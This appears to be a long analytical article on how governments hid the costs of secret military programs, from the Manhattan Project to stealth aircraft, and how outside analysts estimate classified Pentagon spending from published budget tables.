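The final bill was about five times Bush's estimate. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. Of this, 63 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 21 percent to the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, and 4 percent to the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. Some costs were in other budgets. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* leaves out $76 million, in 1996 dollars, that the Army Air Forces spent to modify 46 bombers, train their crews and supply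 their base.

The Manhattan Project was large, but it made up a small part of wartime spending. The Congressional Research Service (2009) calculates that it took 1 percent of federal outlays in its peak year. Wellerstein estimates that about $7 of every $1,000 the United States spent on the war went to the bomb, and that the B-29 bombers cost more.

### Seven legislators, and one who kept asking

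Because the project had outgrown the Engineer Service account, its leaders decided they had to tell someone in Congress. On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders. Stimson explained the cost, Bush the physics and Marshall the bomb's place in the war. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed the Senate's two party leaders and the two senior members of its subcommittee for military spending. All seven legislators promised to help with the money and prevent public discussion.

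Edmondson found that one of the senators was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. She also read the House and Senate floor debates on the spending bill. One senator objected to a provision that he thought had nothing to do with the military, but nobody asked about Expediting Production.

The questions came from members who had noticed the construction sites. Senator Harry Truman wanted to send his committee, which investigated waste in war spending, to Hanford, but the War Department refused. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, a Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations, toured Army sites at his own expense looking for extravagance. He became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. Patterson talked him out of a visit about a year before the memo.

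The funding came up again in February 1945, when the Expediting Production account ran short. The 1944 law limited how much the Army could move between accounts, so the War Department asked a House subcommittee for permission to transfer more. In closed session, Patterson said the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object.

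On February 24 Patterson met Engel and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, and brought along General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Patterson told them he did not know what the project was for, only that it was the Army's most secret and most important work and that Bush and the country's most capable companies were behind it. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the spending on land, roads, housing and factories.

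Patterson had until the following Tuesday night to decide, because the House was due to debate the money on Wednesday. He recommended giving Engel the breakdown, which he thought would satisfy the congressman "for the time being." Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor by promising that he could see some of the project's outlying installations. In May, Engel, Taber and three other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge and returned ready to support the next year's budget.

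In his memo, Patterson described a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's size and cost. He noted that the sites employed 120,000 people, who had been difficult to recruit, and that members were hearing about the project from constituents. By early 1945, he and Stimson were managing the secret almost week by week.

### Leaks, censors and Soviet spies

The secret also leaked to the press. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that Truman's committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington State. A Spokane newspaper and the wire services picked up the item. Around the same time, Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft system as saying that the Oak Ridge works were secretly making a weapon that might end the war. The federal Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they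 spread widely. Its rules were voluntary, but editors had agreed to follow them. Since June 1943 the rules had covered atomic energy and certain elements, including uranium and plutonium.

Army security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations during the war, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks came from carelessness. Truman learned roughly what the project was for and told a constituent.

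The Soviet Union learned much more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and the Army sergeant David Greenglass passed on secrets from Los Alamos, and the Army did not discover the spying there until after the war. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, according to which investigators had stopped any "substantial amount" of information from getting out.

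Secrecy also caused problems inside the project. Groves allowed each worker to know only what the job required. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this rule had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because scientists could not put two and two together when "the two two's were in a different compartment." Groves believed the rule had made people work faster by keeping them to their own tasks. Szilard's figure is hard to check, and he had disliked the rules from the beginning, but several scientists who accepted that the rules were necessary also thought they wasted time and talent.

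The public learned of the project on August 6, 1945, when Truman, by then president, announced that an atomic bomb had destroyed much of Hiroshima. He put the cost at $2 billion.

### The U-2 and CORONA

In 1954, President Eisenhower approved a spy plane that could fly above Soviet air defenses. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history, describes an early meeting about it. The Air Force promised to divert jet engines from those it was already buying for its bombers and tankers, because a separate order might reveal the project. When Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, asked who would pay for the airframes, nobody answered and everyone looked at him, apparently expecting the CIA to pay.

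The CIA paid for the U-2 from its Contingency Reserve Fund, which its director used for covert operations and could spend on his signature alone. The agency could therefore pay quickly as well as secretly, and Lockheed needed cash at once to keep working. The company delivered 20 aircraft for $18,977,597, including $1.9 million in profit, according to Unredacted's *The Secret History of the U-2* (2013). The price was under budget, though it did not include the Air Force's engines.

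The CIA's *Contract No. SC-58 Lockheed Aircraft Corporation* shows how CIA and Air Force money mixed once the plane was in service. The CIA set aside $56,000 for Lockheed engineers' services through December 1957. Its comptroller would record the sum as a firm obligation when the Air Force transferred "No Year" funds, which never expire. The CIA's director would then certify the spending under the CIA Act of 1949. Auditors would have seen a transfer to another agency in the Air Force's records and a certificate in the CIA's.

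The CIA passed off its U-2 flights as weather research by the government's civilian aeronautics agency. Soviet radar tracked the first flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and Moscow protested in private. Both governments then kept quiet, the Americans because the flights were illegal and the Soviets because they could not stop them. On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. Washington announced that a weather plane had gone missing, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the pilot had been captured alive. The CIA kept flying U-2s elsewhere until 1974.

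CORONA, the first successful American spy satellite, used the same arrangement on a larger scale. Eisenhower approved it in February 1958, again with Bissell in charge for the CIA. The agency bought the cameras with its secret funds, while the Air Force paid for the rockets and launches through a public program called Discoverer. The Air Force presented Discoverer as scientific and engineering research. The first film came back from orbit in August 1960. Discoverer was an awkward cover because it flew so often and published so little for a research program, and in 1962 the Air Force stopped using the name and launched the satellites without explanation.

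CORONA passed to the National Reconnaissance Office, flew until 1972 and cost about $850 million. President Carter acknowledged in 1978 that the United States photographed other countries from space. But CORONA itself stayed secret until February 1995, when President Clinton ordered the release of its pictures, more than twenty years after its cameras had become obsolete.

### A mining ship that did no mining

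In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific in about three miles of water. The CIA decided to raise it, but the ship this required was too large and unusual to hide, so the agency needed a plausible owner for it. Howard Hughes, a billionaire known for secrecy and odd ventures, let his company pose as the owner, and the company announced that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* would mine metal-rich nodules from the seabed. Hughes had no outside shareholders who might ask when the mining would make money.

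The ship lifted part of the submarine in the summer of 1974 while Soviet vessels watched nearby. Its cover failed because of a burglary that June at a Hughes office in Los Angeles. The burglars took company papers, and the investigation led police and reporters toward the CIA. The Los Angeles Times printed a partly mistaken account in February 1975. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, phoned editors to ask them to hold the story, and most agreed. The columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it on March 18, and the newspapers that had held it then published it.

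Press reports at the time put the cost at about $350 million, and later accounts go as high as $800 million. The CIA had planned to return for the rest of the submarine but gave up once the Soviet Union knew where the ship was going.

### Chevaline

In the early 1970s Britain's Conservative government began a project, later called Chevaline, to help the missiles on its Polaris submarines get through the Soviet defenses around Moscow. The plan was to harden the warheads and surround them with decoys. The Labour governments of Harold Wilson and James Callaghan continued the project from 1974 to 1979. Only a small group of ministers knew the details. The Ministry of Defence paid for it out of its general spending on research and production, and no published line named it.

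The Labour leaders had a political reason for secrecy, besides the military one of keeping the project from the Soviet government. Their party had promised not to build a new generation of nuclear weapons, and many of its own members of Parliament would have objected.

In 1972 officials expected the work to cost about £175 million. By January 24, 1980, when Defence Secretary Francis Pym told the House of Commons about it, the estimate was about £1 billion. Even after adjusting for high inflation, the cost had roughly tripled. Pym's new Conservative government was about to ask for money to replace Polaris altogether, and it had no reason to protect its predecessors. In 1982 the parliamentary committee that examines public spending complained that such a large project had gone on for so long without appearing in the accounts the committee was supposed to check.

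### Stealth aircraft

The F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber began as special access programs. Their shapes and materials reflected so little radar that air defenses would detect them late or not at all, and the Pentagon kept them secret to delay the search for a countermeasure.

Lockheed received the contract for the F-117 in 1978, and the plane first flew in 1981. It entered service in October 1983 at a remote base in Nevada, where pilots flew it only at night. In July 1986 one crashed in a national forest in California, killing its pilot. The Air Force closed off the site and refused to say what had crashed. Reporters already suspected that a secret stealth fighter existed, and a toy company was selling a model of what it might look like. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the plane until November 1988, when it released a single blurred photograph. It said the plane now had to fly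 in daylight and train with other aircraft. Development, production and construction for 59 aircraft cost about $6.6 billion.

The B-2's existence was never much of a secret. In August 1980, during an election campaign, the Carter administration announced that the United States had stealth technology, and President Reagan's 1981 plan for nuclear forces included a new stealth bomber. The plane's appearance and most of its cost remained secret until Northrop rolled out the first one in November 1988. The government had spent more than $20 billion by the time it flew the following July.

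The Air Force wanted 132 B-2 stealth bombers for about $70 billion, or more than half a billion dollars each. It could keep a development program secret with the help of a few committees, but buying a fleet at that price required votes from hundreds of legislators. Support collapsed once the price was public and as the Cold War ended, and the Air Force received 21 bombers.

### The A-12, hidden from its own superiors

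The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft planned for the Navy's carriers. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won the development contract in January 1988, with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was in good shape. In June the two companies told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, before any aircraft had flown and after the government had paid about $2.7 billion.

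Cheney had not lied. A Navy inquiry found that program officials had passed the more optimistic cost estimates upward and discounted an analyst's projection of a large overrun. Such optimism is also common in open programs, so secrecy was not the only cause, but it meant that fewer people were cleared to check the figures. Steven Kosiak of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research group, argues in Military.com's *Pentagon Budget Goes Black* that weak scrutiny and compartmentalized information contributed to the A-12's troubles. He calls the system's record "mixed" and counts the F-117 and the B-2 among its successes.

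Much as Szilard had, the contractors complained that the government had withheld what it learned about stealth from other secret aircraft, so they had to solve the same problems again. The courts could not decide whether this was true, because the evidence was secret. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides with the money they already had, and they settled in 2014.

### What ended each secret

The shares in the table are approximate. For every program except the Manhattan Project, the figure is the average annual cost as a share of a typical defense budget of the time. The Manhattan Project's figure is its share of all federal outlays in the peak year.

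| Program | Cost | Share per year | Source of the money | Who did not know, and for how long | What ended the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $1.9 billion | 1% | General Army accounts | Public and most of Congress, 3 years | Use in war |
| U-2 | $19 million for 20 airframes | under 0.1% | CIA reserve fund, Air Force engines | American public, 5 years | Soviet missile |
| CORONA | $850 million | 0.1% | CIA secret funds, Air Force launches | Public, 35 years | Presidential order |
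| Glomar Explorer | $350–800 million | 0.1–0.2% | CIA money behind a private company | Public and Soviet Union, about 5 years | Burglary, then press |
| Chevaline | £1 billion | 1–2% | General defense spending | Parliament, about 7 years | Announcement by a new government |
| F-117 | $6.6 billion | 0.2% | Special access program | Public, 10 years | Need to fly by day |
| B-2 | over $20 billion by first flight | 1% | Special access program | Public (design and cost), 7 years | Rollout and the price of a fleet |
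| A-12 | $2.7 billion paid | 0.3% | Special access program | Senior officials (overruns), up to 2 years | Contractors' losses |

The costliest programs were not the first to be exposed. The U-2 took the smallest budget share in the table but stayed secret only about half as long as the F-117. Chevaline probably took the largest share, yet Parliament heard nothing about it for about seven years. The Glomar Explorer and CORONA were similar in scale, but the Glomar Explorer became public within a year of its main operation, while CORONA stayed secret for a generation.

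A project's cost did affect how many people the government had to tell. Stimson went to seven legislators, and later let five members of the House into Oak Ridge, because the cost of the bomb had grown from $400 million to nearly $2 billion. The whole of Congress joined the argument over the B-2 because of the fleet's price. In both cases, officials came under pressure when they had to ask for more money than their existing arrangements could supply.

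A large project also has physical effects that secret funding cannot hide. Engel and Truman noticed the bomb project because they heard about land purchases, housing, labor shortages and a guarded site, not because they read appropriations bills. Edmondson's search of the debates suggests that nobody else found it in the bills either. This is good evidence that money is easier to conceal than construction, though it comes from a war in which editors accepted censorship and most legislators accepted Stimson's word. Engel was close to forcing an investigation after less than three years, and in peacetime he would probably have had more allies.

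More of these projects were exposed because of their use than because of their size. The bomb, the U-2 and the F-117 all became public because the United States used them or wanted to use them more freely. But CORONA flew more than a hundred missions without exposure, so use alone is not enough. People on the ground could not see what a satellite was photographing, and the Soviet Union had little reason to complain in public after it began flying spy satellites of its own. When the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, by contrast, Khrushchev could use the wreckage and the live pilot to disprove a false American statement.

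Leaks and accidents did less damage than their number would suggest. The Manhattan Project stayed secret despite more than a thousand leaks, and the F-117 despite a fatal crash, because an outsider who learned one fact still could not work out what the whole program was. The Glomar Explorer's cover was more fragile because it depended on a single false claim about who owned the ship and why, and one press story was enough to destroy it. Editors' attitudes also mattered. In 1943 the censors could get an article withdrawn, but by 1975 Colby could only delay one for a few weeks.

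Politics influenced the timing of two disclosures. Pym disclosed Chevaline when his government wanted a debate about its replacement, and the Carter administration revealed stealth technology when its opponents were accusing it of neglecting defense. Leaks also prompted the stealth announcement. Aviation Week, the Washington Post and ABC News had reported on the technology days earlier, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave those leaks as his reason for confirming it. If a secret depends on elected leaders agreeing to keep it, a change of leaders can end it, however its budget is hidden.

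The table includes only programs that have become known, so it makes exposure look more common and quicker than it is. A program that stayed secret until it ended, and whose files remain closed, cannot appear in it. Tacit Blue, an experimental American stealth aircraft, flew from 1982 to 1985, but the Air Force revealed it only in 1996. Any table like this one would have omitted it until then, and might still omit it if the Air Force had kept its files closed.

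The missing programs are probably small. Tacit Blue cost about $165 million and involved a single aircraft. A project on the scale of the atomic bomb project leaves behind factories, contaminated land and tens of thousands of former workers, all of which are unlikely to go unnoticed for decades after the work stops. A few hundred people with a modest budget could much more plausibly have kept a secret since the 1970s or 1980s.

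## How do analysts estimate hidden spending from published budgets?

Representative Engel went to look at building sites because the Army's 1944 spending law contained almost no detail. The Pentagon's budget now includes hundreds of pages of public tables. Outsiders can use them to estimate how much of the money is secret and which service holds it, but seldom what it is spent on.

Three Department of War tables matter most. *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists what the military wants to buy in fiscal 2027. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) covers research and development, and *Exhibit O-1* (2026) covers running costs such as maintenance and training. For each line item, the tables give the actual figure for fiscal 2025, the amount Congress provided for fiscal 2026, and the request for fiscal 2027.

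### Blank spaces and code words

Budget readers had less published information in the 1980s. In April 1986 the Philadelphia Inquirer sent a reporter, Tim Weiner, to Washington to look into stories about $1,000 wrenches and $6,000 coffee pots. Weiner later told C-SPAN that his copy of the Pentagon's budget had hundreds of blanks where dollar figures should have been, and code words where he expected names or descriptions. According to IRE, an association of investigative reporters, he studied thousands of pages of budget documents line by line to find military items that had disappeared. His 1987 series estimated the black budget at $35 billion.

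One item that disappeared in those years was the research budget of the Defense Mapping Agency, which prepared the data that guided bombers and cruise missiles. It grew from $70 million in 1983 to a request for $207 million in 1985, and then the published budget stopped listing it. A reader with the older editions could spot the missing line and make a fair guess at its size.

Legislators who could see the secret figures were not much better placed to study them than reporters working from the public tables. In *The dark secret of the black budget*, Weiner describes Representative Larry Hopkins going alone to a lead-lined room in the Capitol for a briefing on one expensive program. Hopkins could not take notes or keep copies of the papers, and he compared the briefing to "the hose treatment."

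### Adding up the labeled lines

The Pentagon now prints many of the missing amounts in lines titled "Classified Programs" and numbered 999. A reader can total them by searching each table for that title and adding up the amounts in one column.

In *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request*, a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Harrison (2009) found that $35.8 billion, or 17 percent, of the acquisition funding in that year's request was classified. Acquisition here means procurement plus research, and the classified money was split almost evenly between the two. More than 80 percent of it was in the Air Force's budget.

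The Congressional Research Service (CRS) count of $89.9 billion for fiscal 2025 also includes running costs. That is 10.6 percent of the Pentagon's $849.8 billion discretionary request, the part that Congress funds through yearly appropriations. CRS warned that the figure may leave out classified programs that the budget documents do not label as classified.

Harrison's 17 percent and the Congressional Research Service's 10.6 percent are shares of different totals, so they do not show that secrecy declined between 2010 and 2025. Harrison divided by acquisition funding alone, while the Congressional Research Service also included pay, fuel and maintenance, where a smaller share of the money is secret.

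The choice of total matters even more for fiscal 2027. The labeled lines for research and procurement come to about $90 billion, excluding any small Army and Navy purchases. That is 12 percent of the acquisition request. But $280 billion of that request is "mandatory" money, which the administration wants outside the yearly appropriations bills, and none of it is in the labeled lines. Without the mandatory money, the classified share is 19 percent. Both percentages are correct, so anyone quoting one should say whether the total includes mandatory money.

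### Subtracting everything with a name

Before fiscal 2008 the Pentagon did not always print its classified lines, so Harrison had to use the residual method for earlier years. He added up every itemized amount in an account or research category and subtracted the sum from the Pentagon's total for it. The difference was money the Pentagon had included in the total but not itemized.

The method is easy to try on the fiscal 2027 request because the answer is printed there in a classified line. The large account "Other Procurement, Air Force" has a heading called "Other base maintenance and support equipment." The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

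| Line under the heading | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|
| Special Update Program | 5,099.4 |
| DCGS-AF (a network for sharing intelligence) | 316.2 |
| Mobility equipment | 288.9 |
| Engineering and bomb-disposal equipment | 248.0 |
| Personal safety and rescue equipment | 88.0 |
| Base procured equipment | 81.7 |
| Fuels support equipment | 81.1 |
| Base maintenance and support equipment | 68.1 |
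| DARP RC135 (reconnaissance aircraft) | 31.5 |
| Mechanized material handling equipment | 24.6 |
| Power conditioning equipment | 14.4 |
| **Sum of the named lines** | **6,341.9** |
| **Printed total for the heading** | **33,583.6** |
| **Residual** | **27,241.7** |

The residual is $27.2 billion, which matches the "Classified Programs" line under the same heading to the nearest thousand dollars. Officially classified programs make up 81 percent of the money under this heading, although its name suggests equipment such as generators and forklifts. Another 15 percent is for the Special Update Program, whose purpose is unclear from its title. Lines with a recognizable purpose account for less than 4 percent.

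Small errors in adding up a budget can look like large amounts of hidden spending. For some items, the P-1 lists the full price in parentheses, then subtracts what Congress paid in advance. The Space Force's satellites for tracking moving vehicles, for example, appear as $1,051.6 million in parentheses, then minus $35.0 million, then $1,016.6 million. Only the last number belongs in the sum, and a reader who adds all three counts the satellites twice.

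The printed totals can be wrong too. In a footnote to the P-1, the Department of War admits that a companion volume overstates one defense-wide account by $5.758 billion and understates the Army's missile account by the same amount. Anyone who subtracted the P-1's lines from that volume's defense-wide total would have inferred nearly $6 billion of secret spending that did not exist. Harrison's table has a similar discrepancy for fiscal 2001, where his figures for classified research in the services and defense agencies add up to $8.4 billion, but the printed total is $10.6 billion.

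### Code names and vague titles

The residual method misses secret programs that have their own budget lines under code names. Harrison therefore went through each account again for the years before fiscal 2008, looking for programs whose purpose the Pentagon had not publicly revealed. He picked out code names such as Link Plumeria and Black Light, and titles such as Special Update Program, and added their budgets to the residual.

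Anyone repeating this step has to look up every odd name, because many are not secret. The Air Force's research request for fiscal 2027 includes $66.5 million for Compass Call, a plane that jams enemy communications and that the Air Force discusses openly. Guessing from the name alone is risky. In the 1980s David Morrison of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, believed that secret names beginning with "Seek," such as Seek Axle and Seek Spinner, referred to radars. He had some evidence from public documents about a known radar. But the fiscal 2027 budget has a line for Seek Eagle, a program that certifies aircraft to carry weapons safely.

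Some code names may not refer to real programs. Reason's *Retract Larch* quotes a report on the 2004 budget request in which sources said that certain names might be "accounting fictions." This would affect counts of the programs and guesses about their purposes, but not estimates of the total, because the lines would still contain real money.

Starting with fiscal 2008, Harrison changed methods and took his figures straight from the labeled lines, which left out code-named programs. In his table, the Navy's classified research falls from $2.6 billion in fiscal 2007 to $1.4 billion in fiscal 2008. It seems likelier that this drop came from omitting code-named programs than from the Navy cutting its secret research nearly in half. If so, his figure of $35.8 billion for fiscal 2010 is slightly low by the standard he used for earlier years.

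### Following a line over several years

Analysts can learn more from a vaguely titled budget line by comparing it over several years. In 2009, Harrison cited the Special Update Program as an example of an uninformative title, and the line still appears in the budget. Its cost was $1.52 billion in fiscal 2025 and $1.50 billion in fiscal 2026, and the Air Force has requested $5.10 billion for fiscal 2027. The line labeled as classified under the same heading would fall by $0.7 billion. Together, the two lines would rise by $2.9 billion, but a reader who followed only the labeled one would conclude that the Air Force planned to buy slightly less in secret.

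The next step is to check whether the money moved from somewhere else. The Air Force's missile account has a line with almost the same name, Special Update Programs, which would fall from $546 million to $169 million. That could explain about a tenth of the $3.6 billion increase. In the Space Force's procurement account, Special Space Activities would rise from $712 million to $2.0 billion, so that line is not the source. The increase is probably mostly new money, though it could have come from one of the classified lines.

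Analysts can see how Congress changed a budget request by comparing successive editions of the same table. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) listed a request of $43.9 billion for classified research in fiscal 2026. The next edition, published after Congress had acted, lists $37.2 billion for the same year. The $6.7 billion cut is visible without a program-by-program announcement. Analysts need to save each edition when it comes out, because the next one replaces the request with the amount Congress provided.

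Agencies also move money during the year, and some of the paperwork is public. In a 2026 notice to Congress, the Department of War reprogrammed $111.5 million and named an Air Force research line for classified programs as a recipient. The notice said the change included a "new start," the Pentagon's term for work that Congress has not previously funded. The details are secret, but a reader can tell that a new secret effort began, roughly when it began, and how large the whole transfer was.

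Analysts can also find traces of hidden spending in the documents through which the White House budget office releases money to agencies, which the website OpenOMB collects. In a footnote to one of them, *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Air Force*, the Air Force asks for $1,279 million more in "reimbursable authority," which lets it do work that someone else pays for. Of that, $1,054 million is for classified programs. The customer is not named, and the amount does not appear in the count of labeled lines.

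### Company accounts and payrolls

Some of the evidence comes from contractors rather than the Pentagon. American companies that sell shares to the public must report their sales, usually by division. An analyst can take a division's sales to the government and subtract the contracts listed in the public spending database. If a company's space division reports $10 billion in government sales and the database accounts for $7 billion, the other $3 billion is a rough estimate of its classified work. The estimate is rough because companies book sales over several years as they do the work, while the database records a contract when the government signs it. Averaging over several years reduces this problem.

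A company's losses can reveal more than its sales, because it must tell investors about large losses. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a loss of $950 million on a classified program in its aircraft division. The company did not say what it was building, but a loss of that size showed that the program was large, late or badly priced.

Analysts can estimate an agency's minimum spending from the size of its staff. If an agency employs 5,000 people and each costs about $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, it must spend at least $1 billion a year. If the agency will not publish its headcount, analysts can estimate it from building permits, parking spaces and job advertisements. The method works best for an agency whose main expense is its staff. It would have worked badly for the National Reconnaissance Office in the 1960s, which kept its secret staff small and paid contractors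 to build the satellites.

### The jump in fiscal 2027

Air & Space Forces Magazine compiled figures for classified Air Force and Space Force funding from the budget documents. The table below gives them in billions of dollars, with the changes calculated from the unrounded numbers.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Change from 2026 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 45.0 | 48.0 | 57.0 | +9.0 (19%) |
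| Space Force | 5.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 | +10.8 (164%) |
| Total | 50.4 | 54.6 | 74.3 | +19.8 (36%) |

The magazine reports in its text that the two services' classified budgets would together rise by nearly $9 billion, but that is the Air Force's increase alone. The magazine's table gives a combined increase of $19.8 billion.

In the budget tables, the Space Force's $17.3 billion is a single research line, and the Air Force's figure is within $16 million of the sum of its labeled lines for research, missiles and other procurement. So the magazine counted acquisition but left out $1.85 billion in classified running costs listed in the O-1. It also left out lines with vague titles. Adding the running costs, the Special Update lines and Special Space Activities brings the fiscal 2027 total to $83.5 billion, up from $59.2 billion the year before. Some of the money in the vague lines may not be secret,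 so the fiscal 2027 total is better read as a range from $76.2 billion to $83.5 billion.

All of the growth in the labeled lines is in research. The Air Force's classified research line would rise by $9.7 billion, while its classified procurement would fall slightly. This suggests the growth would fund new systems still in development, but the evidence is weak because the Pentagon sometimes pays for working satellites with research money.

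Classified acquisition would grow only slightly faster than the rest of the department's budget, which would itself grow by a third. The classified share of the total would rise from 18.5 percent in fiscal 2026 to 19.0 percent in fiscal 2027. The Space Force is the main exception, with secret research rising from about a fifth of its budget to nearly a quarter.

Pass-through funding for other agencies cannot explain much of the jump, because it would rise by only $4.1 billion. Even if all $52.3 billion of pass-through funding is in the labeled lines, at least $22 billion of the $74.3 billion must be for the Air Force's and Space Force's own secret programs. The same subtraction for fiscal 2026 gives a minimum of $6.3 billion. The true figures could be much higher, but the change is large enough to suggest that the two services are planning considerably more secret work of their own.

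### Counting the same dollar twice

Analysts can easily overstate the black budget by adding totals that overlap. For fiscal 2025, the government requested $101.6 billion for intelligence, the Congressional Research Service counted $89.9 billion in defense budget lines labeled classified, and the Air Force and Space Force reported $45.1 billion in pass-through funding. The sum, $236.6 billion, is much too high. Most intelligence money is in the defense budget, often in lines labeled classified, and pass-through funding makes up an undisclosed share of that classified money.

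A careful estimate gives a range. The combined total would be $101.6 billion if the labeled lines were entirely for intelligence, and $191.5 billion if they contained no intelligence money. The pass-through adds nothing in either case, as long as it falls within those totals. The true figure is within this range, probably nearer the lower end, but analysts cannot narrow the range further from the published figures. The intelligence totals also include some unclassified spending.

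Analysts could also count the same money twice in the fiscal 2027 budget. The request for the Military Intelligence Program is $19.1 billion above the fiscal 2026 appropriation, close to the $19.8 billion rise in classified Air Force and Space Force lines. Much of this could be the same money in two sets of accounts. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the military intelligence total includes money for the Army, the Navy and other agencies. Because the two increases may overlap, analysts should not add them together and report $39 billion in new secret spending.

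Reimbursable work can create a smaller double-counting problem. If an intelligence agency pays the Air Force $1 billion to run a program, the money can appear in the agency's budget and again in the Air Force's spending authority.

### Requests, ratios and ordinary titles

Comparing a request with an earlier appropriation can distort the apparent increase in spending. Classified research across the whole Pentagon would rise to $58.7 billion in fiscal 2027, which is 58 percent more than the $37.2 billion Congress provided for fiscal 2026 but only 34 percent more than the $43.9 billion the Pentagon had requested. Comparing the two requests better shows what the Pentagon wants, because the 58 percent figure partly reflects last year's cut, which Congress could repeat. The Air Force and Space Force table also compares a 2026 appropriation with a 2027 request.

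Estimates for the same year can differ for this reason too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon’s Black Budget Soars to Cold War Heights* reports that Steven Kosiak, Harrison's predecessor in this work, found $30.1 billion in classified spending in the fiscal 2007 request. Harrison's table, published three years later, gives $34.5 billion for fiscal 2007. Congress added a great deal of war funding that year, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

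Estimates based on past ratios are a poor substitute for actual figures. Before the Air Force published its pass-through figure for fiscal 2027, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* noted that the pass-through had typically been 21 to 22 percent of the department's budget. It applied that share to a total of about $397 billion and suggested that the pass-through could be $80 billion or more. The magazine presented this as an assumption, and the published figure was far lower because the Air Force's and Space Force's own budgets had grown much faster than the pass-through.

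The hardest programs to find are those funded under ordinary titles, which the Congressional Research Service's warning covers. The army paid for the atomic bomb through Expediting Production, leaving no residual and no code name. Analysts can partly check a line by dividing its cost by the number of items it buys. The Space Force bought two GPS satellites in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026 and wants two more in fiscal 2027, at about $324 million, $319 million and $340 million per satellite. These steady prices give no sign that the line also pays for something else. A price that doubled without explanation would deserve a closer look. But many lines do not list quantities, and the check will miss small amounts hidden across many lines. Any count from published budgets is therefore likely to be too low for the categories it covers, provided that the analyst has avoided double counting.

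### When the Pentagon publishes less

All these methods depend on documents that the government could stop publishing. In March 2020 the Pentagon asked Congress to end a 1989 legal requirement to produce an unclassified version of the Future Years Defense Program, its five-year spending plan. Congress would still receive a classified version. The Federation of American Scientists found the request among dozens of other legislative proposals, which the Pentagon no longer routinely posted on its website.

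The Pentagon argued, much as the National Reconnaissance Office had in 2017, that adversaries could use data-mining tools to combine the plan with other public information and "derive sensitive information by compilation." But the plan's most sensitive parts, such as future intelligence spending, could already be classified. The rest was mostly ordinary information, including lists of planned construction projects.

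Military Times' *Pentagon denies it seeks to hide future budget information* reported on April 3, 2020 that, after the federation publicized the proposal, a Pentagon spokesman said there would be "no reduction in any currently provided information." The proposal would have removed the legal requirement to give the unclassified plan to Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service. The spokesman may have been sincere, but without that requirement, any later official could have stopped publishing the information without asking Congress.

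Losing the five-year plan would mainly make it harder to follow a budget line over several years. The plan can help readers tell whether a sudden increase is a single large purchase or the start of a long program. Without it, they have to wait for the next budget. The Pentagon also wanted to drop the requirement that officials certify the plan's data as accurate. Errors happen even in budget documents that many people check, as with the misplaced $5.758 billion in the fiscal 2027 budget.

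If the Pentagon stopped printing its classified lines, as in some years before 2008, a reader could still find the amount by subtraction. The residual method is more vulnerable to the merging of ordinary lines with classified ones. If forklifts, radios and secret satellites all appeared in one sum, the residual would include both public and secret spending, so it would give only an upper limit on the secret part. The Air Force could make this change by printing a shorter table, without classifying anything new.

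## How accurate were the estimates when real figures came out?

Official releases, accidental disclosures and leaks have revealed enough true figures to check some of these estimates. Outsiders came within about 15 percent of the total intelligence budget when they had a recent true figure to start from, and missed by a third or more when they did not. They were less reliable on how the agencies divided the money, and least reliable on what a secret budget line paid for.

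### The hearing record of 1994

In July 1994, under pressure from the White House and the CIA, Congress rejected a proposal to publish the total intelligence budget. By November a House subcommittee had published most of it by mistake. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Congress Mistakenly Publishes Intelligence Budget* (1994), by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, collected the figures from different pages of a printed hearing record. For fiscal 1995 the Pentagon had requested $16.3 billion for the national intelligence budget (including $3.1 billion for the CIA) and $10.4 billion for tactical intelligence, which supports military units. The total was $26.7 billion, plus a few hundred million for the FBI, the State Department and other civilian agencies.

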